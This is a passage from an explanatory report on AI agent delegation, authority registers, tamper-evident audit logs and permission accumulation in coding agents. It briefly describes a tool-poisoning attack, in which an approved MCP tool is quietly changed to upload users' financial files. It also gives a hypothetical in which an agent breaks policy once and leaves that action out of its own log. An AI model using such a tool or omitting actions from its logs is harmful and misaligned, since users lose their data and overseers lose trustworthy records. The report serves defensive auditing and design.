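A record of the chain is complete only if it includes every handover. If the purchasing agent gives its own token to the sub-agent, the sub-agent's requests look to supplier A as if they came from the purchasing agent. If the sub-agent instead replies with a message such as "order the motor from A", and the purchasing agent does so, the tokens correctly show who placed the order but not who chose the supplier.

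Bucci and colleagues use the term "shadow delegate" for a helper that an agent brings in without permission. The helper can't do more than the agent could, but the principal never agreed to it and the log doesn't show it. A short-lived sub-agent's records may also be lost when it stops. Bucci and colleagues propose that each party attest to what it received and passed on, much as software companies are starting to document where the parts of their programs come from.

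Kasselman and colleagues require a tamper-evident log that records, at a minimum:

- the agent, and the user or system it acts for, if any
- the resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time, and an identifier that links related requests
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- later changes such as a revocation, and their cause

The linking identifier lets an investigator match the pump company's entry for the motor with supplier A's. But the list doesn't include the grant or its version, so the investigator would still have to find out which text was in force at 10:04. The draft recommends but doesn't require that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain behind a task.

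### What a valid chain does not prove

Valid credentials can go on authorizing actions after their purpose has ended, which Bucci and colleagues call "ghost execution." This can happen even when every signature is valid and every agent appears in the log. Suppose a mechanic gets the old motor running again at 9:50 and tells the manager, who forgets to tell the agent. The agent's token is valid until noon, so at 10:04 it orders a new motor.

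The chain can also begin with someone who had no right to grant the permission. A perfect chain of tokens for the September permission to add suppliers would lead back to the purchasing manager, but it would not show that she had exceeded her authority.

The chain also would not show that an action served its purpose. An agent might order the more expensive of two suitable motors because supplier A's e-mail praised it. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose can include a summary of the agent's goal, which would help someone judge the order afterwards. But even when signed, that summary is no easier for a program to enforce than the purpose field in the pump company's grant.

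Bucci and colleagues give a real example from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A person and an AI agent wrote a draft about this gap in delegated authority and submitted it through an open route on GitHub, without authorization from the working group concerned. An automatic notification revealed the submission. The contributor was valid according to the records, but nobody had checked whether the group wanted the draft.

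### Whether existing standards are enough

Kasselman and colleagues think many people are inventing new schemes for agents without knowing what already exists, which could lead to incompatible products and repeated work. They propose combining existing and emerging standards first, then looking for what is missing. NIST takes a similar view. The weaknesses it draws from public comments and talks with industry are old ones: shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, and so many approval requests that people click "allow" without reading. These comments and talks are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they don't measure how often each weakness causes harm.

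South accepts that OAuth works well in simple cases, where one organisation controls the systems and the agent works while the user is present. It may fall short when an agent crosses company boundaries, runs for a long time without its user or serves several people at once. When agents start sub-agents, South finds no clear mechanism for narrowing authority at each step.

Bucci and colleagues object that a valid credential, however carefully a company issues it, is too little evidence of an agent's authority. Authority depends on circumstances that may have changed, so someone has to judge it when the agent acts. For example, a system may renew a token at 3 a.m. even though the manager's reasons for starting the job the previous morning no longer apply. Bucci and colleagues want a standard that specifies what a system must check when the agent acts and what it must do if the check fails.

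One check they propose is whether the person the agent acts for can still direct or stop it. They distinguish five conditions: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If the person is away for an afternoon, the agent carries on. If the person seems impaired, the agent continues with actions authorized in advance but doesn't treat new instructions as authoritative. If the person stops responding, control passes to someone the person named earlier, as it might under a power of attorney.

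A company can handle much of this by naming a deputy, as the pump company did in version 6. The gap is real for someone's personal agent, because an ordinary token still works after its owner has had a stroke. The diagnosis is the weak point, because Bucci and colleagues would infer a person's condition from signs such as responsiveness and changes in behaviour. Software could therefore wrongly take an agent away from someone who is merely busy or has changed their mind. They acknowledge that who should have the authority to decide is an open question.

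Both sides want checks to continue after the first login. Kasselman and colleagues already require systems to stop relying on an earlier approval when they receive notice of a revocation or a higher risk. But someone has to send that notice, and no one does when a mechanic repairs a motor. The draft doesn't specify how to turn a job into a list of permissions or what form the company's policy should take.

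For the pump company, existing standards are probably enough to establish which agent placed an order and for whom. Version 6 also requires that stock be low or that a mechanic have asked for the part. A program that checks this requirement against current records before each order can verify the agent's authority at the time it acts, without any new protocol. The check would block the order for the unnecessary motor only if someone had closed the mechanic's request, and a new standard would have the same limitation.

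Others want to make the job part of the protocol. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a protocol called AAuth in which the agent's "mission" is an object that systems can refer to. Bucci and colleagues welcome this but point out that AAuth doesn't currently support attenuated delegation. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have a different proposal, also called AAuth, that extends OAuth. Flanagan reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that the IETF's OAuth group spent part of September discussing whether its long-standing assumptions still hold for agents.

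### Where the proposals stand

None of these documents is a finished standard. The OpenID Foundation published South's paper in October 2025 as a call to action. In March 2026 the foundation responded to a separate NIST request about agent security and described a gap between the detailed controls people expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

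Kasselman and colleagues released the third revision of their draft in July 2026. By September, an IETF working group on software identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, called AIMS. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a great deal. In November, IETF participants held an exploratory session on tracing delegation by agents.

NIST began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released the August post and a summary of the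 responses. It finished its guidelines on protecting tokens in September and published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October.

The responses are meant to shape a project that demonstrates agent identity with commercial products. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project description as future work and invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the page's new term for AI.) The concept paper limits the first phase to agents within a company's control and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project may therefore help the pump company more than supplier A, which must decide whether to trust someone else's agent.

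The Decentralized Identity Foundation's documents are at an earlier stage. The threat model by Bucci and colleagues is an editor's draft, and Bucci and Lu's report is a "pre-draft" whose abstract is still a placeholder.

### Privacy and lock-in

A log that names everyone involved also reveals what people do. Kasselman and colleagues want an agent's identifier to stay the same for as long as its identity lasts. This helps auditors, but services that compare their records could use the identifier to track the agent, and so its user, across sites. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what that means for the people they act for.

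The login provider can collect such a record too, which is a concern with OpenID Connect because it generally relies on a central provider to issue and validate tokens. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder keeps and can show in part. The purchasing agent might prove that the pump company had authorized it to spend up to $2,000 without revealing which employee had asked for the motor. But companies have less experience renewing and revoking such credentials on a large scale, and South and colleagues expect most to combine them with ordinary tokens.

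Kasselman and colleagues suggest opaque tokens where privacy matters. An opaque token contains no information that someone who sees it can read, so a service has to query the authorization server to find out what it means. Because the server's operator can see these queries, opaque tokens protect users from outsiders better than from the operator.

Companies also have secrets to protect. South and colleagues suggest that a summary of the agent's goal could help a service direct the agent to the right place. But if supplier A learns that the test bench has stopped and production is waiting, it may raise its price. Supplier A mainly needs to know that the pump company accepts responsibility for the order. The company could keep the employee's name and the reason for the order in its own log, under a reference number that also appears in the supplier's log. The supplier would then depend on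 the company to produce those details in a dispute.

South and colleagues also suggest that websites reserved for people could admit agents linked to a verified human. That would be better for users than a ban on all agents. But a person who could previously use a site anonymously might have to prove who they are before their agent could enter.

Identifiers can also tie customers to a vendor. South warns that AI companies may each build their own identity system for agents. Every supplier would then have to connect to each system separately, and each system would have its own security flaws. If the pump company moved its agent to another vendor, it might have to register it again with every supplier, and old log entries would contain a name that the new vendor couldn't look up.

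Open formats reduce this risk. In SPIFFE, a format that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, an identifier starts with the name of the domain that issued it. A pump company that issues identifiers under its own domain can change vendors without renaming the agent. Most people with a shopping assistant have no such system. According to NIST, work on agent credentials tied to a consumer's own identity is still in its early phases, and consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

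## Keeping a dated record of every change

A log entry can identify the agent and the person it acted for. To find out whether the agent was allowed to act, someone also needs the grant as it stood that day. The pump company has changed the purchasing agent's grant five times, so the answer depends on the date.

An authority register is the dated record of every grant, its versions, who gave it, and when it ended. For any past day, it should show what an agent was allowed to do, who allowed it, and whether anyone knew at the time.

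### Why settings and action logs are not enough

In December the purchasing agent's settings show a limit of $2,000 an order and permission to add suppliers. The limit was $500 until April, but the new figure replaced the old one, and the settings don't show who agreed to the change. Settings also describe effective authority, which is what the agent is able to do. If the IT administrator ticked an extra box by mistake in June, that permission looks the same as those the company meant to give.

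An action log records only what the agent did. If the agent had permission to add suppliers in October but first added one in December, the October log contains no trace of that permission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) likewise notes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run can show what it did. Even together, the configuration and the log don't show who gave the agent permission.

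Many companies keep policy files in a version-control system such as Git, which saves each version with a date and the name of whoever saved it. This is close to a register, but the date is when someone typed the change, which may not be when it took effect, and the name may belong to a developer carrying out somebody else's decision. The register's entry for September should name the purchasing manager and the row of the delegation schedule she relied on. A reviewer could then see that the schedule didn't let her add suppliers, provided the company had also kept the schedule's old versions.

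### Two dates for every grant

Each entry in the register needs both the date the grant took effect and the date someone recorded it. Database researchers call these valid time and transaction time, and call a table that keeps both "bitemporal".

Suppose the pump company's repair depot has its own purchasing agent, with a limit of $500 an order. The manager raises the limit to $2,000 with effect from 1 June, but a clerk enters the change only on 10 June. On 5 June the agent places an order for $1,500. The clerk never overwrites a row. When a row turns out to be wrong or incomplete, the clerk marks it as replaced and adds new ones:

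| Row | Limit | Applies from | Applies until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 1 January | No end date | 1 January | 10 June |
| 2 | $500 | 1 January | 1 June | 10 June | – |
| 3 | $2,000 | 1 June | No end date | 10 June | – |

To look something up, the reader has to choose two days: the day d of the action, and the day k whose state of knowledge matters. If a row applies from a until b, and stood in the register from s until t, the answer consists of the rows where

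a ≤ d < b and s ≤ k < t.

If d and k are both 5 June, only row 1 qualifies, so the limit was $500 and the order was three times the limit. If k is changed to 10 June or later, row 3 qualifies instead, so the limit was $2,000 and the order was within it.

An auditor testing the company's controls needs the $500 answer, because the order went through even though nobody who consulted the register on 5 June could have found authority for it. Either someone had raised the limit in the payment system before the register was updated, or the payment system was not enforcing a limit. An auditor checking whether the purchase was properly authorized, and so whether anyone has to ratify it, needs the $2,000 answer. A register with only the $2,000 figure would hide the control failure, while one with only the $500 figure might lead the company to blame someone for exceeding a limit that the manager had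 already raised.

The $2,000 answer holds only if the manager had decided by 1 June. Zhao's worked example includes a policy under which a person must approve a grant before the agent acts on it. A page that the manager signed on 1 June would satisfy such a policy, even though the clerk was slow. If she decided on 10 June to backdate the new limit because she had just seen the order, that would be much closer to ratification, and the company should record it as a ratification of one purchase. The two dates in the table are the same in both cases, so the register also needs the date of the decision and some evidence of it.

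Corrections work the same way. Suppose the manager notices on 20 June that her signed page gives 8 June as the start date. The clerk adds new rows, and the limit now shown for 5 June goes back to $500. An auditor who reported on 15 June that the order was within the limit can still show that the report matched the register as it stood that day.

### What else needs a version

What an agent can do with its permissions also depends on its tools. In the ordinary Model Context Protocol, a tool's definition has a name, a description and a list of inputs, but no signature. A client typically asks the user to approve a tool once and doesn't check the definition again. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes how a provider can exploit this. In its example, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that downloads pictures. Weeks later, the provider keeps the same version number but changes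 the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them.

ETDI is an extension to the protocol under which the provider signs each definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client stores a hash of the definition that the user approved. When it next fetches the definition, it verifies the signature and compares the two:

- If the version number is new, the client asks the user to approve the tool again.
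- If the number is the same but the content has changed, the client logs possible tampering and asks again.
- If the number is older than the approved one, the company's policy decides whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.

A definition can also include a hash of the technical contract between the tool and the service behind it, so a change to that contract forces a new version. But the client never sees the code on the provider's server, so if the wallpaper provider changes only that code, the signature and the hashes still match. As Zhou and Zhang put it, ETDI's records support decisions about authorization, while services have to enforce the limits. The more modest benefit for the register is that an entry can record exactly which definitions the company had approved when it made the grant.

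The model and its instructions need versions because they affect how the agent uses its authority. If the pump company switches to a new model, or adds "prefer suppliers that deliver within two days" to the instructions, the agent may spend differently under the same grant. To check whether the agent in use is the one the company documented, Zhao would compare the identifiers in each run's records with the versions in force. These identifiers cover the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval gates. Current guidance offers little help with the controls. A July 2026 NIST draft covers only the documentation of models and datasets, and leaves whole systems for later. Zhao has suggested to NIST that its template should also include a question about what determines whether an action the model proposes takes effect.

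Changing an approval rule can affect how freely an agent acts, even if its limits stay the same. Version 6 of the purchasing agent's grant requires the manager to approve every order above $1,000. If somebody raises that threshold to $1,800, the agent's limit is still $2,000, but it can place orders for nearly that much without the manager's approval.

Some companies let a language model give approvals. Their registers should hold the model's version, its instructions and any threshold it applies. The log also has to keep the model's input and answer for each decision, because the model may answer differently if it is given the same request again.

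### Naming the grant in each log entry

Kasselman and colleagues' draft standard, which its working group now calls AIMS, doesn't include the grant or its version in the minimum log fields. Zhao points out that these fields also omit an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an e-mail. An investigator might try to infer the version from the time of the action, but the result can be wrong.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system in which a scheduled agent holds a long-term authorization that can't itself be used to act. At the start of each run, the system issues a short-lived authorization that refers to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the manager tightens the rules at 10:00, the change reaches the agent at its next run. An order placed at 10:04, in a run that began at 9:55, may therefore be based on rules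 that the register lists as replaced.

AgentBound issues a receipt for each decision. The receipt contains the proposed action, the delegation's identifier, the version number and hash of the owner's rules, each verdict, and the final outcome. It also contains the version of the contract in which the receiving site states what the action does there. The agent signs the receipt, and then the AgentBound service signs all of it, including the agent's signature, so that neither can later swap in a different action or set of rules.

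In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Delegation d-118 permits the launch, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review. The stricter result applies, so a person has to approve the launch. An auditor can later check the decision by fetching version 3, confirming its hash and rerunning the decision. This works only if the company has kept version 3 and ordinary code can apply the rules. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

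Separate fields also make a log easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores eight kinds of information about each action, including the version of the policy that applied, the person who approved it, and the versions of the code involved. The researchers planted an incident in a simulated log and looked for the check that had let it through. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search on the right field returned just that entry. The researchers wrote the incident and the queries themselves, but an auditor who wants every order under version 5 of a grant would face much the same problem.

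### Making alterations visible

The entry date in the register is useful only if nobody can change it afterwards. A clerk who changed "10 June" to "1 June" would make the depot's order look properly recorded from the start. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such a change, though it does not prevent it.

The simplest method is a hash chain like Mandato's, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so a change to an entry can be detected from the next. A change to the last entry goes undetected because no entry follows it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the end of the log. Anyone who controls the whole log can also hide an edit by recomputing every later hash. To check an old entry against the latest hash,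 an auditor has to process every entry in between, and there may be a million of them.

A Merkle tree makes that last job much shorter. For a log of four entries, it works like this:

1. The log's software hashes each entry, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It hashes them in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄).
3. It hashes the results together: R₄ = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄). This is the root, and it depends on every entry.

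Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator sends the entry along with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals R₄, the entry is in the log in exactly that form. This is an inclusion proof. The auditor needs one hash for each level of the tree, and a log has to double in size to gain a level. A tree with 20 levels holds

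2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries,

so about 20 hashes prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million. At 32 bytes each, they come to 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since the auditor last looked. Suppose it now has six entries. The tree keeps the first four together, so the new root is

R₆ = H(R₄ ∥ h₅₆),

where h₅₆ is the hash of the last pair. The auditor has kept R₄, so the operator needs to send only h₅₆ and R₆. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to R₄, and the auditor's calculation would not produce the new root. Larger logs need more hashes for this, but still very few. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events requires only 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove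 their identity, relies on both kinds of proof.

An operator could still keep two logs, show one to the purchasing manager and the other to the auditor, and give each of them valid proofs. The remedy is for a witness outside the operator's control to keep the latest root and accept a new one only with a consistency proof. Readers then check that their root matches the witness's. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the same people who run the agent may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust those people.

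Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain to help detect changes to its log. It builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries, combines the root with that of the previous batch, and publishes the result. The researchers forked a log at ten points and detected all ten forks by comparing the copies with the published roots. Without publication, they detected none. They estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Entries made since the last publication can still be changed, so larger batches cost less but leave entries unprotected for longer.

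Most companies probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider one justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, and consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. The pump company could e-mail each day's root to its outside accountant and to supplier A. If it had sent them a root on 2 June, nobody could later pretend that the depot's new limit was already in the register then, because that root would not cover the entry.

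### What an intact log cannot prove

These methods protect the date on which the clerk made the entry, but not the date on which the limit took effect. The clerk typed that second date, and hashing doesn't check whether it was correct. The methods also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

Zhao gives a short proof of the second point. Suppose an agent obeyed its policy throughout a month. In a second version of that month, it took the same actions but also broke the policy once and left that action out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, and its signatures and hashes verify in both, so no method that relies on the log alone can tell them apart. In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues made 28 omissions and fabrications in the records that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over those records flagged none of them, while a log kept outside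 that software flagged all 28.

To confirm that an agent always followed a policy, an auditor therefore needs a record of its actions that neither the agent nor the team running it writes. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent e-mails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant for each outside recipient and attachment beforehand. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records what went out. For the month of March, the auditor meets several situations:

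| What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|
| All three agree on an e-mail, its recipient and its attachment | The e-mail followed the policy |
| The agent's log has a user's click on "confirm", but the server's complete log has no grant | The e-mail broke the policy |
| The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three e-mails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth, since a person may have used the same account |

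One proven violation refutes the claim that the agent followed the policy all month. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every e-mail at the gateway to a grant. An e-mail without a matching grant counts as a violation only if the record of grants is complete for that period. If part of that record is lost, the auditor can report only poor record-keeping.

The pump company can compare the purchasing agent's log with its suppliers' invoices. An invoice without a log entry points to an order that the agent's log left out or that someone else placed. A log entry without an invoice may mean that the order failed. Reading a file produces no invoice, so to check file reads the company would need a record from the system that stores the file.

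The register has the same problem, because a missing entry proves little if managers sometimes change settings first and record the grant later. The company could configure its authorization server to issue credentials only for grants that are already in the register. That would have stopped the depot's order on 5 June, but the manager would have had to wait for the clerk. The register would still omit authority that nobody writes down, such as the authority the board in *Hely-Hutchinson* gave its chairman by letting him act.

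### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets explicit logging duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that buys seals is unlikely to be classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention grants of authority or tamper-evidence.

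*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, in particular data-protection law, provide otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, sets the same minimum for providers.

None of this applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for sensitive uses take effect on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. A 2026 amending law postponed both sets of rules, partly because technical standards were late. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so companies have a strong reason to wait for the standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.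 By 21 October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management.

Two standards on logging are in development. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The European one, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) presents the two as complementary. At the end of September, Zhao found the international standard at the final-draft stage and the European one still awaiting approval. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but it is a draft for voluntary use and creates no legal duty.

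Older rules for particular industries can be stricter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires stockbrokers to keep many records for three or six years. Stockbrokers who keep these records electronically must either make them impossible to overwrite or keep a time-stamped trail of every change that allows the original to be recreated.

Six months is too short a time to keep entries in an authority register. A company that deleted them then would no longer have the record of a January grant when it questioned a December order. Companies should keep the record of each grant for as long as anyone might dispute an action taken under it, often years after the grant has ended.

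### Storage and privacy

These records take little space, so storage is a weak reason not to keep them. An entry in Agent Flight Recorder takes 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log, and recording it takes about 48 millionths of a second. An agent that acted once a second for a year would produce about 16 GB of entries. The e-mails and documents it handled could take far more space, but the company can store those separately and delete them sooner. The register takes far less space because the purchasing agent's grant has had only six versions.

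Privacy is the more serious problem. The log shows which employee asked for what and when, and may contain customers' letters. People may have a legal right to have such data erased, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to erase the data without breaking the chain. The log's hashes cover each decision and a fingerprint of the content, while the content is stored alongside them in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and the outcome of each decision remains on record.

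Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. But the software derives these keys from a single key for the whole batch. Anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance by court order, can read every entry in the batch. Deleting the key to a single entry also doesn't erase the entry, because someone with the batch key can regenerate the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether erasing data by deleting keys satisfies European data-protection law. The answer may depend on how easily someone can link the remaining data to a person.

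Hashes can also reveal short texts. If an entry's content is just an employee's name and an amount, anyone who has the hash can try every employee with every likely amount until a combination matches. The usual defence is to add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and to delete that number along with the content.

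## How fast permissions accumulate

Between January and December the pump company widened the purchasing agent's authority four times and never narrowed it. In September the company gave the agent permission to add suppliers because of a shortage of seals. The shortage soon ended, but the agent kept the permission.

Permission accumulation is growth in an agent's standing permissions because people add them more often than they remove them. Suppose a company adds a permissions a month to an agent and removes a fraction r of those it already has. The number N then changes from one month to the next by

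N(t+1) = N(t) + a − r·N(t),

and levels off at a/r. With two additions a month and one permission in twenty removed, the agent ends up with 40. If the company removes only one in forty, it ends up with 80, and if nobody removes any, the number never stops growing. An agent can therefore collect far too many permissions even if people add them slowly.

### Why people add more than they remove

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, an order fails, a mechanic complains, and somebody fixes the problem that afternoon. An unneeded permission causes no such failure, so nobody complains about it. Removing a permission is also risky for the person who does it. If the agent still needs it, that person gets the blame for the next failed order, while leaving it in place will probably do no harm that month.

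*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often grant too much access when they resolve an access-denied error. Many work by trial and error because the error message tells them too little about what was missing. If they grant too little, they find out at once because the user is still locked out. *Multiview*, which presents a tool for diagnosing these errors, points out that administrators may not discover they have granted too much until an attacker has exploited it.

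AI agents speed this up by asking for permission many times a day, often with a button that grants it permanently. According to the review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this "always allow" button is the most common way for products to spare users repeated prompts, and each click adds to what the agent may do without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found automatic approval in 80 of them. It attributes this to the number of prompts and to the fact that they show a command but not what it will do to the user's files.

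### What a click on "always allow" stores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied the source code of eight coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. In each agent, they found where the code decides whether to ask the user and traced that decision back to the click that could change it. They checked their reading of the code by storing an approval and varying one feature of the next command at a time.

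Four of the agents turn a click into a lasting rule, but the rules differ greatly in width. Suppose a developer lets an agent run the command "python3 report.py" and clicks "always allow". Three later commands would fare as follows:

| Agent | What the agent stores | python3 report.py --all | python3 upload.py | rm -r reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool, "shell" | Runs | Runs | Runs |
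| Gemini CLI | The name of the program, "python3" | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Codex | The opening words of the command, here "python3 report.py" | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| OpenCode | The whole command, for one project | Asks | Asks | Asks |

The last command deletes a folder, and a developer who uses Goose has already allowed it by approving a report. With Codex, whether the command is allowed depends on how many of a command's opening words the rule contains. A rule that contains only "python3" is as broad as Gemini CLI's.

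Goose and Codex also discard the reason for the approval and the project it came from. Codex stores its rules in a user-level folder, so an approval in one project applies in all the others. The developer probably thinks she has granted one command, perhaps with small variations, but the agent's authority covers everything the stored rule matches.

Of the other four agents, Cline and Continue rely on settings that cover a whole capability or tool, OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation, and the only rules Aider stores are refusals.

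### The share of actions that pass without a question

Counting rules would be a poor way to compare these agents, since one rule in Goose does more than a hundred in OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues instead measure how many actions the stored approvals let through. Let G(h) be the approvals an agent holds after h ordinary tasks, so that G(0) is empty, and let M(G, a) be the agent's decision on action a, either "allow" or "ask". Their measure, conditional history exposure, is

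CHE(h) = Pr[ M(G(h), a) = allow | M(G(0), a) ≠ allow ].

This is the share of actions that would need approval in a fresh installation but run without a prompt after h tasks. It excludes actions the agent never asks about, such as those its maker considers harmless. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, and the researchers tested the stored approvals on actions that had not been used to create them.

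Goose reached 1.00 after one task, so it no longer asked about any of the test actions. Gemini CLI reached 0.12 after one task, 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex had reached only 0.12 and OpenCode 0.11.

The matching rules account for most of this. Nearly every command-line task needs the shell, and in Goose one approval of the shell covers every later command. Gemini CLI requires a new approval for each program. Different tasks presumably share many programs, so Gemini CLI's exposure rose by 32 points with the second task and by only 40 more over the next 62 tasks. In Codex and OpenCode, an earlier approval covers a new command only if the two commands are very similar, and most new tasks involve new commands.

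Codex and OpenCode came out surprisingly close, given that Codex's rule is looser on paper. Zhang and colleagues conclude that how much a rule lets through depends not only on its precision but also on how far past work overlaps with future work. That overlap may be larger for a real developer than in a benchmark of unrelated jobs. Someone who works on one project for months runs the same commands repeatedly, so OpenCode would probably let through more than 11% of her agent's actions, though she would already have approved those commands word for word.

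The figures probably overstate the pace for a cautious user. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the test program chose "always allow" when Goose asked, whereas a person can also say yes just once. Nobody removed any approvals between tasks either, so r was zero. And the measure counts all actions equally, whether they list the files in a folder or delete them. It shows how quickly an agent stops asking, which is only part of the danger. (Stored approvals did also make attacks on the agents succeed more often.)

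The same choice arises for agents that don't write software. Suppose the purchasing manager clicks "always allow" when the agent proposes the $620 motor. If the software stores only the name of the order tool, she has agreed to every later order, at any price and from any supplier. If it stores the supplier as well, she has agreed to every later order from that supplier. If it stores the whole order, she has agreed to more of those motors at $620, and the agent will ask again about the seals.

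### Rules in Claude Code's settings

Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of approvals in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking.

Most of these rules were close to unlimited. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives. A short Python script can delete a folder or send a file to a stranger, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically the same, although a rule for Python looks narrower. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one of these two kinds.

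The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That pace can't last much more than a year, because by then every user would have one. The share also tends to rise because a user who writes one rule and forgets it still counts for as long as the rule stays in the file. It doesn't show how many rules each user has or how often anyone deletes one.

Users can also stop permission prompts without writing a rule. Anthropic found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips all permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

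Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its product, which is a reason for some caution. From 14 August, an automated checker replaced the prompts by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The checker ignores the very broad rules while it runs but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The change has therefore probably reduced the day-to-day effect of the accumulated permissions without removing them.

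Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

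The gradual rise doesn't prove that individual users changed. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. Anthropic adds that the product prompts users about every action by default, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts and later learned how to change the settings.

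### Unused permissions in cloud systems and companies

Surplus permissions are much older than AI agents. Companies that rent computing from cloud providers give permissions to employees and programs alike, and Microsoft has published several estimates of how many go unused:

| Report | Finding |
|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions |
| 2023 | Identities used 1% of the permissions granted |
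| 2024, with data from 2023 | Identities used 2% of the permissions granted, and half of the permissions were high-risk |

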